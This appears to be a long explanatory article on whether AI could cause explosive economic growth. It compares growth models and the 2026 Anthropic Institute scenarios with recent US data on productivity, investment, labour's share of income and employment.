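$$Y=A\,(K+L)^{0.9}M^{0.1}$$

Each additional machine now has less of the fixed input to work with, so the return on capital falls by about 7 percent every time K + L doubles. Growth stops when the return falls to 0.14, which just covers depreciation and households' impatience. Labour then also earns 0.14, compared with 0.5 in a fully automated economy without the fixed input.

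In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy always passes the threshold at which labour stops being scarce, even if some tasks always remain for people, provided people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero (Proposition 10). This happens because capital eventually stops accumulating while automation continues.

This is a true ceiling, but it may be very high. With A at 0.5 and one unit of the fixed input, the return reaches 0.14 only when the capital stock has grown from 4.6 to about 118,000 units and output has risen roughly ten-thousandfold. Growth slows much earlier. It would be about 12 percent a year, instead of 18, just after full automation, and about 5 percent once capital had grown a hundredfold.

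Under the same assumptions, labour would remain scarce for centuries in the business-as-usual scenario, whereas in Korinek and Suh's simulation it stops being scarce after 25 years. Their simulation must therefore assume a much scarcer resource or a less productive economy. It illustrates how such a limit works but is not much help in predicting when the limit would apply.

Better technology raises the ceiling on output. If the fixed resource receives 10 percent of income, output can grow ten times as fast as A, so a 1 percent yearly improvement in technology would support 10 percent growth. But the formula assumes that the resource's share of income stays at 10 percent however scarce the resource becomes. If industry can't easily economise on energy or minerals, that share will rise and growth will stop sooner.

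The Foundation for American Innovation objects that explosive growth depends on the knife-edge assumption that inputs an economy can accumulate have an exponent of exactly 1. The objection is correct for growth that lasts forever without better technology, since with an exponent of 0.9 that growth eventually ends. It matters less for a few decades of fast growth.

### Physical work, data and adoption

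Without capable robots, AI could raise output by less. If purely cognitive work is 10 to 20 percent of the economy, as Korinek estimated, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 11 to 25 percent, assuming σ is 0.5 and there is no reallocation. Jones and Tonetti's broader figure of a third of GDP implies a 50 percent increase. Robots could remove this limit, but even Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which is sympathetic to the possibility of explosive growth, acknowledges large uncertainty about both the price of robotic hardware and the computing power needed to replace a worker.

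A lack of data may also delay automation. A system that handles insurance claims needs records of how people handle them, and those records accumulate only as people do the work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a task model of this process. Performing a task generates data that makes machines more productive at it and sometimes at similar tasks. Machines take over a task once they become cheaper than people, so the data workers generate gradually helps machines replace them.

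When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, machines eventually do almost everything. Production still requires the tasks where data is scarce, so data accumulates there too. But the last part of the process is slow. With a fixed capital stock, the human share of tasks follows a power law. For example, if people did 40 percent of tasks in year 10, they might do 20 percent in year 20, 10 percent in year 40 and 5 percent in year 80. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, whereas in the business-as-usual scenario every halving takes the same time.

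Data can also spread unevenly. In one variant, a core of closely related sectors produces data that mostly benefits those same sectors. They automate quickly, while people still do most of the work elsewhere. This could describe an economy where AI transforms software long before it affects construction.

But the data requirement only delays explosive growth in this model. When Farboodi and colleagues let households invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if returns to additional data diminish steeply. Data makes machines better at tasks they already do, opens up new tasks, and never wears out. Wages stagnate in the long run.

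Slow adoption could hold growth down by spreading the gain from AI over time. Suppose AI could eventually raise output tenfold. Output would grow 26 percent a year if firms needed ten years to put AI to use, 12 percent if they needed 20 years, and 6 percent if they needed 40. A long delay can therefore prevent explosive growth if the total gain is finite, but only postpones it if the gain has no limit.

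### What people want to buy

Demand can slow growth through the Baumol effect, in which the goods AI makes cheaper take up a shrinking share of spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to goods whose production improves by 20 percent a year, and half to services that improve by 2 percent. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, total growth falls from about 11 percent a year to 7 percent after ten years and 5 percent after 20, when the fast-improving goods account for only 16 percent of spending.

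Computers have already followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income attributed to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The price of computing power fell faster than firms increased their use of it.

Demand permanently limits growth only if people continue to want things that machines can't supply. Some of these things may be physically scarce, such as houses by the sea. People may also insist on a human teacher or therapist, but that limit would disappear if they came to accept a machine instead.

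*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, criticises economic studies of AI for focusing on productivity and rarely asking what the extra output will be for. New technologies create the most value when they meet needs that people could not meet before. Task models can't show whether AI will do that, because they combine all output into a single good that people always want more of.

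A separate worry is that people who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas used several models to test whether this could shrink the economy. In one, automation benefits the generation that owns capital today and leaves later generations worse off. He concluded that growth probably won't turn negative, because the necessary conditions are too extreme, but it could still be lower than expected.

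The Korinek and Suh model suggests why growth can continue even if wages collapse. After full automation, more than half of all spending goes on new machines, and the owners of capital consume the rest. Weak consumer demand could hold growth down if investors stopped expecting anyone to want what those machines would produce. The model rules this out by assuming that all savings are invested.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

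The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas combine many of these limits. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding, and they show that even a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. But they argue that such a result requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
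2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on things that require messy jobs, human contact or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and have bet money on a related claim. They offer 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast.

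They recommend considering how rich people will be before considering growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This is a useful check on casual predictions, such as an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, but it isn't evidence that such growth can't happen.

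The fifth assumption is not always necessary, because the 18 percent growth in the Korinek and Suh model does not require technology to improve. Research becomes essential if machines are much less productive than that model assumes. With A at 0.2, for example, growth could reach double digits only if technology also improved.

Cyberattacks would have to be very destructive to prevent explosive growth by themselves. If they destroyed an additional 5 percent of the capital stock every year, growth after full automation would fall from 18 to 15.5 percent. However, damage to one essential system can stop many others, so the loss could be much larger than the value of the system that failed. Jones points out that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, since somebody could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system.

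The first two assumptions are the most demanding, because automation has to reach physical work and slow-moving industries within 15 years. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the probability that all five hold would be 17 percent. But they are linked. AI that can do almost any work would probably also speed up research and leave fewer goods that require people, so the probability would be higher than 17 percent.

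Economists can reject explosive growth and still expect a much larger effect than Acemoglu does. In Moll and Imas's baseline, growth of 4.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent would make the economy 27 percent larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. That is more than 20 times Acemoglu's estimated gain in GDP of about 1 percent.

### The case for explosive growth despite the limits

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and found that none decisively rules it out. They concluded that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast if AI can broadly replace human labour.

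They give three reasons to expect such an acceleration. The AI workforce can grow quickly, because an economy can spend additional income on chips to run more digital workers. A growing workforce also produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so doubling all inputs may more than double output. And rapid automation can cause a surge in output even if automation stops before machines can do everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, an earlier version of their review, adds that growth models, including ones without increasing returns and ones in which investment takes time, often predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all tasks.

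That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share many simplifications. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu's opponent warns that a simplification may stop being harmless when a model is applied far outside the conditions it was built to explain. Besiroglu replies that growth accelerated by a similar factor after the invention of agriculture and again during the industrial revolution. He adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Their experience shows that an economy can build factories and retrain workers at that speed. But because those countries could copy existing technology, it doesn't show that the leading economies can invent what they need equally fast.

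Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates AI development together with the wider economy, challenges the argument about bottlenecks more directly. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, and strengthening them rarely prevents the acceleration.

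Bottlenecks are compatible with a period of explosive growth if automation is fast enough. An economy with the same elasticity might start with people doing all the work. If AI makes 30 percent of the tasks unlimited and workers move to the other 70 percent, output rises to about 2.5 times its old level, and the remaining human tasks prevent it from rising further. If the change takes five years, output grows by 20 percent a year until it reaches that ceiling. Epoch AI considers GATE's default timing too aggressive. If the same automation took 15 years, output would grow by about 6 percent a year, not far above Moll and Imas's baseline.

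## A 2026 model with small, large and extreme effects by 2030

The three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* also differ in how much work AI takes over and how quickly. Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published the model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic. Jones also co-wrote the study of past automation and bottlenecks. The scenarios use the same equations with different assumptions about the technology, and the resulting US economy is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger at the start of 2030 than it would be without AI.

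Korinek and colleagues describe the scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. They write that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's, but the company sells AI, and its data on how people use Claude are one of the model's inputs. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll were among the economists who commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that lets readers change the assumptions, nobody asked the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

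### How the model works

The model divides workers into two groups. The first group works in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62.4 percent of US workers. The second group is everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, whose tasks AI does not affect directly.

AI can reach only some cognitive tasks by 2030, and people use it for each of those tasks only some of the time. For example, a law firm might use AI to review half of its contracts while its lawyers review the rest unaided. When people use AI, it either assists a worker or replaces the worker with capital. Automation may also create new tasks for people, which the model places in cognitive occupations.

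The effect on productivity again follows from Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × portion of that work done with AI × gain on each task

In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. The simulations use the full formula for combining tasks, which gives 2.9 percent before any contribution from research. Tasks are weighted by pay. The gain is measured as the logarithm of the rise in productivity, which is close to the percentage cost saving when the gain is small.

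Automation lowers the demand for cognitive workers, and because their pay adjusts slowly, employers lay some of them off. These workers can look for jobs in cognitive or other occupations, but they search much less effectively outside their own group, since a software engineer can't immediately become a nurse. Unemployment rises when workers lose cognitive jobs faster than other employers hire them.

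In the model, AI also speeds up research, because research receives a share of GDP and AI raises GDP. But even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model has no feedback from research to automation, and Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound. Any acceleration from self-improving AI has to be built into the assumed capabilities. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such AI, so the small research effect is not evidence that automating AI research matters little.

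### What changes between the scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could affect 14 percent of the work people do, measured by pay, and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all human work. The 14 percent figure is based on work-related use of Claude. Korinek and colleagues chose the one-tenth figure by judgement, informed by Census Bureau surveys in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They set it below 18 percent because firms that use AI do so for only a few tasks.

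The values for 2030 are assumptions:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Portion of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automated rather than assisted | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
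| Portion of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of human work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. These figures include work where AI only assists. In the modest scenario, AI does 2 percent of the work on its own, compared with 27 percent in the extreme one.

In every scenario, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, labour's starting share of income is 60 percent, and GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. The scenarios also share assumptions about research, how investment responds and how fast cognitive wages adjust.

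Even in the extreme scenario, the assumed saving of 55 percent is well below the 80 percent that Claude estimated from its own conversations. The assumed speed of adoption is more extreme, since the share of work done with AI would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

### Results for 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
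| Human work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
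| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The modest scenario would be hard to detect in national statistics. In the substantial one, growth would exceed the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, and unemployment would stay within its usual range.

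In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. GDP is 1.32 times what it would have been without AI, and labour receives 45 percent of it. Total labour income is therefore 0.45 × 1.32, or about 0.60, of GDP without AI, which is also labour's share without AI. The owners of capital receive the entire gain, which raises their income by 81 percent.

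Although total pay is unchanged, pay in cognitive occupations falls 31 percent because wages are lower and there are fewer jobs, while other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would take a yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. After that transfer, everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI.

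Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this too pessimistic. He argues that some of the adjustment happens without anyone losing a job, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. This would help over a decade but, as he concedes, not much by 2030. He also points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Those benefits were temporary and less than a third as large as the transfer in the extreme scenario.

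### The modest scenario and Acemoglu's estimate

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's calculation in almost every input:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent

Modest scenario: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.72 percent

The factors are the work AI can affect, the portion of it on which firms use AI, the gain on each task, and labour's share. Multiplied together, the first two give 4.6 percent of tasks for Acemoglu and 4 percent in the modest scenario. For the second factor, Acemoglu asks which tasks firms can profitably automate, while Korinek and colleagues ask how widely people use AI.

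The GDP gains differ more, at 1.16 percent for Acemoglu and 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, mostly because of investment. Investment adds about 0.5 percentage points to Acemoglu's TFP gain and about 0.9 points in the modest scenario, where capital grows by 2.3 percent. In that scenario, automation moves some tasks from people to capital, so firms need more capital than the rise in output alone would require. When Acemoglu assumed a larger investment boom, he got a GDP gain of 1.56 percent, almost the same as the modest scenario.

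The larger disagreement is about timing. Acemoglu spread his gain over ten years, while the modest scenario reaches a slightly larger gain by the start of 2030, when use of AI is still rising. The modest scenario is the lowest of the three, yet it is more optimistic than his forecast. Some reviewers still told Anthropic that it understates the effects already visible in the data.

### The extreme scenario and AGI in five years

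The extreme scenario's growth of 15.4 percent a year is close to the 18 percent that Korinek and Suh found after full automation, but in it AI does only about half of cognitive work and no physical work. Displaced workers can still move to jobs that AI doesn't affect, and the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, machines take over every task, including physical ones, and wages collapse after about three years.

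Growth in the extreme scenario also could not continue indefinitely without robots, because physical work would eventually limit output. Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker found another job and investment responded in the same way, the model's formulas imply that GDP would be just under six times its level without AI. The extreme scenario therefore resembles Korinek and Suh's burst of automation, in which growth is very fast for some years and then slows, more than it resembles their five-year path to AGI.

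Investment also works differently in the two models. In Korinek and Suh's model, households choose how much to save, and their consumption grows by 15.4 percent a year only if capital returns about 35 percent after depreciation. In the 2026 model's extreme scenario, the return rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 model lacks this link between growth and the required return, and they plan to add it.

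The omission makes the extreme GDP figure look too high, even if one accepts the assumptions about AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56 percent larger capital stock would add capital worth about two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take more than half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. Foreign investors could pay for part of this, and Korinek and colleagues argue that the world can build computing capacity within a year or two. But they also say their assumption implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide.

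### How much depends on capital and wages

Korinek and colleagues tested how the results change when investment responds more or less strongly. They measure the response by how much capital increases when its rental price rises by 1 percent, which is 3 percent in the main simulations. The table shows the extreme scenario, with total labour income calculated from GDP and labour's share of it.

| Response of capital | GDP | Average wage | Labour's share | Total labour income |
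|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% | 41% | −17% |
| 3 (main simulations) | +32% | +10% | 45% | about 0% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% | 47% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% | +17% |

So labour income is unchanged in the extreme scenario only because of the chosen value. If capital is scarcer, its owners can charge more for it, and workers as a group lose even though GDP rises by a fifth. The first row deserves at least as much attention as the second, because the main simulations already require enormous investment. Even the first row requires extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

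Workers can also lose income when AI is less powerful. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's capabilities and adoption with the extreme assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search, and set the response of capital at 1. GDP was then 7.2 percent higher, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of the gain in GDP. Workers are most at risk when AI replaces many of them but saves little on each task, because there is then little extra output to share.

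Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends mainly on how fast wages adjust. The main simulations assume that cognitive pay moves halfway each year toward the level that would keep everyone employed. If it adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, it would fall 42 percent below its path without AI, and overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent. If it moved just a tenth of the way each year, it would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but overall unemployment would reach 15.2 percent. The unemployment figure of 11.9 percent is therefore far less certain than it looks, especially since Korinek and colleagues say that economists have no agreed value for the speed of adjustment.

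The effect on GDP is smaller, a gain of between 29 and 37 percent. If displaced workers could also move into other occupations immediately, the model's formulas would give a gain of about 44 percent. Slow movement between jobs reduces the possible gain by roughly a quarter in the extreme scenario.

### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

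The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation. AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and displaced workers would need about eight months to find new work.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. The model calculated GDP and unemployment from their answers; respondents did not forecast either. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. (The web page rounds these to 10 and 5 percent.) For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain was between 3 and 19 percent. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents were in line with the extreme scenario.

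The result depends heavily on how people are asked about AI's capabilities. People in cognitive jobs expected AI to handle a median of 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. If 27 percent is right for all cognitive work, AI could affect about 17 percent of human work, below even the modest scenario. The eight tasks may be a poor sample of what office workers do, or people may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are. The survey measures public beliefs about AI, so it is weak evidence about what will happen.

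### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is robots. Wages outside cognitive work rise by 34 percent in the extreme scenario because AI cannot do that work, which becomes relatively scarce. Capable robots would raise output further but remove this protection from automation. Korinek expects them fairly soon. The slides for his June 2026 Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), list "self-replicating robotics devaluing physical labor" among the next symptoms of an economic take-off.

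The scenarios end in 2030 mainly because they leave out robots. Tabarrok used the published code to extend them to ten years, and found that only the modest scenario would then require a transfer from capital owners to keep total labour income from falling. This is a useful correction to the idea that a lower labour share must mean lower pay. But the extension assumes that AI becomes extremely capable yet remains unable to do physical work for the whole decade, and it keeps the generous assumption about how much investment responds.

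The model also cannot produce a recession. In reality, people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to layoffs in businesses that AI does not affect. Unemployment could then rise well above 12 percent in the extreme scenario. A boom in data centre construction would counteract this for a time by creating demand for workers and materials. Several reviewers asked Anthropic to state more clearly that the model leaves out these effects.

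Policy could change the results in either direction. Governments might support displaced workers' incomes and spending, and Korinek argues that fiscal policy is the best tool against disruption concentrated in particular sectors. Political opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development could slow AI down, but Brown (2026) notes in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that none of the scenarios includes these obstacles. The model also leaves out wars, large cyberattacks and other catastrophes, so all its figures assume that highly capable AI causes no disaster.

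Some reviewers doubted a more basic result, that occupations exposed to AI will shrink. This result follows partly from the model's elasticity of 0.5, which means that when AI assists a worker, half of the labour saved goes into doing more of the same task and the other half becomes available for other work. Some studies of occupations support an elasticity above one. In that case, cheaper cognitive work would raise demand so much that assistance would draw people into those jobs. Automation would still displace workers, but employment in cognitive occupations could grow if enough of AI's use were assistance.

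## What the economic data show and which results would decide the matter

In September 2026 Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would show how fast AI capabilities improve, how quickly businesses adopt them and how much productivity rises. National statistics can settle only part of the disagreement that soon. A large enough productivity gain by 2034 would prove Acemoglu wrong. But no economy yet has machines that can do nearly all work, so for now the data can test Korinek and Suh's model only by showing whether the United States is following one of the paths they gave dates for.

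### Productivity

The papers imply very different rates of TFP growth, even in the first year. In the Korinek and Suh model, automating tasks raises output even if capital and labour stay the same, and growth accounting counts that increase as TFP growth. The rows below for their scenarios follow from their production function and starting values.

| Path | TFP growth in the first year |
|---|---|
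| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.07 points on top of the usual rate |
| Business as usual | 0.9% |
| AGI in 20 years | 4.3% |
| AGI in five years | 17% |

US TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, the same as its average since 1987. If the economy had been following either of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios since their paper appeared in March 2024, it would already look different. The data closely match their business-as-usual scenario, but that match is less informative because the scenario is meant to resemble ordinary growth.

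TFP figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027, but figures for output per hour come out every quarter. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), slightly more than the preliminary figure in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. So productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but at a rate close to its postwar average.

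The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They also think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects.

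Productivity figures are too noisy to confirm an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates. The revision from 2.1 to 2.4 percent is more than twice the 0.12 points a year that AI adds to GDP in the higher of his two main estimates. If yearly productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points, a ten-year average is uncertain by about half a point a year, or roughly 5 percent over the decade. National data therefore could not distinguish a ten-year TFP gain of 0.66 percent from one of 3 percent, but they could reveal a gain of 10 percent or more.

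Comparing industries removes some of the noise. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, sorts industries by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the differences between the groups have been fairly steady over time. If AI were already raising productivity substantially, those differences should be widening.

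Even this comparison can mislead, because statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue. A law firm that uses AI to do the same work at a lower price may therefore appear to produce less, unless the price index captures the cut. The benefit of AI in one industry may also show up in its customers' output.

### Investment and GDP

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment, which the construction of AI infrastructure was driving. An annual rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a year. GDP rose by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself, and nonfarm business output was only 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier.

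Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a good use for it. Suppose builders and their equipment work extra hours to produce $10 billion of data centres. GDP rises by $10 billion, but the inputs rise too, so TFP doesn't change. Once the data centres open, growth accounting credits capital with the output they add. TFP rises only if the computing power is worth more to the economy than it costs.

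A company that buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan adds $1 billion to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Soto and colleagues adjusted for this in an estimate that combines software, computers, data centres and power facilities. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but imports cancelled much of the contribution in some quarters. Carollo and colleagues also report sharp price increases for memory chips and other inputs, so some of the additional spending bought no additional computing power.

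An investment boom can also hide productivity gains. Firms that adopt AI have to redesign procedures, clean up data and retrain staff. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year on this, its measured output may fall by 5 percent, although those employees have produced something of lasting value. National accounts omit much of this work. When the work later raises output, recorded capital does not rise to match, so measured productivity overstates the improvement. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

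If workers nationwide shifted 1 percent of their time to such projects, measured productivity could fall by about 1 percent, which is more than the whole TFP gain Acemoglu estimates. But the J-curve can explain weak productivity growth only temporarily, because measured growth recovers once the time spent on reorganisation stops rising, even before the projects pay off.

Investment tests the Korinek and Suh model more directly than current GDP growth does, because households in the model must save 56 percent of output to sustain growth of 18 percent a year. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026. That was double the total for all of 2025, but only about 0.7 percent of US GDP. The companies also invest their own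 profits, so bond issuance understates their total investment. Still, investment in the whole economy would have to more than double as a share of GDP to reach the model's level.

### Labour's share of income

Published figures for labour's share range from about 50 to 66 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Labour's share |
|---|---|
| Employee pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income, third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |
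| Nonfarm business, third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |
| Acemoglu, private business | 57% |
| Korinek and colleagues' 2026 model | 60% |
| Korinek and Suh | 66% |

The lowest figure comes from *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026). It leaves out everything self-employed people earn. Its denominator, gross domestic income, includes sales taxes and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, neither of which is a payment for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' nonfarm business series adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work and excludes government and owner-occupied housing.

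Labour's share is higher in models than in the national accounts because models divide all income between labour and capital. Suppose, roughly as in recent US data, that total income is 100, of which employees receive 49.6, the self-employed 7 and the government 7 in taxes on production. If two thirds of self-employed income is payment for work and the taxes are left out, labour's share is 54.3 out of 93, or 58 percent. The 60 percent in the 2026 model is therefore compatible with the 49.6 percent in the national accounts. Comparing a model's starting share with a later official figure from a different series would show a large fall in labour's share that never happened.

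Labour's share in the nonfarm business series fell from 54.1 percent in early 2026 to 52.7 percent by the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both accounts predict some decline. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of their cost. Even if AI took over those tasks completely, the direct loss to labour's share would be about 2.5 percentage points in ten years.

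In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, labor's share of income falls by about 0.3 percentage points a year. On their 20-year path to AGI, it would drop from 66 percent to between 44 and 60 percent within five years. The lower figure assumes no new capital, and the higher one assumes enough investment to keep the return on capital at its starting level.

The labor share's recent decline of more than a point in two quarters is fast enough to fit the 20-year path but too brief to establish a trend. Rising profits could also explain the decline. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year, and companies can increase profits by raising prices without automating anything. If AI were the main cause, the labor share should fall most in the industries that use AI most.

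### Employment

The clearest sign that AI affects jobs is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs. If young people in these jobs make up 2 percent of all workers, this gap amounts to only 0.4 percent of total employment.

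Results from other countries are weaker. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount showed no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

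*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research, shows a similar split. US companies that adopted AI cut junior hiring by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were below 1 percent.

The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI has made employers reluctant to hire young people. It doesn't contradict the US finding, which is about the additional gap in exposed jobs. But many exposed jobs are in technology companies, which may have cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. The evidence that AI caused the gap would be stronger if the gap appeared in many countries and grew with firms' use of AI.

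Employment data are a weak test of the Korinek and Suh model, which assumes that displaced workers immediately find other tasks. Wages are a better test, because on the AGI paths they eventually collapse for everyone, including people whose own work AI has not changed. US hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which was slower than productivity but not a collapse. On the 20-year path, wages would be a late warning, since they rise slightly in the first years.

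### What AI can do and how much firms use it

AI capabilities have improved much faster than any of these economic measures. METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, about a tenfold increase every year, models would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

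Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, and success half the time is not enough for many jobs. Soto and colleagues point out that they also measure what is technically feasible, not what is profitable. A firm has to connect the model to its own systems, which can be expensive, and then pay for computing each time it uses the model. Acemoglu tries to account for this gap by using a figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed work that is profitable to automate.

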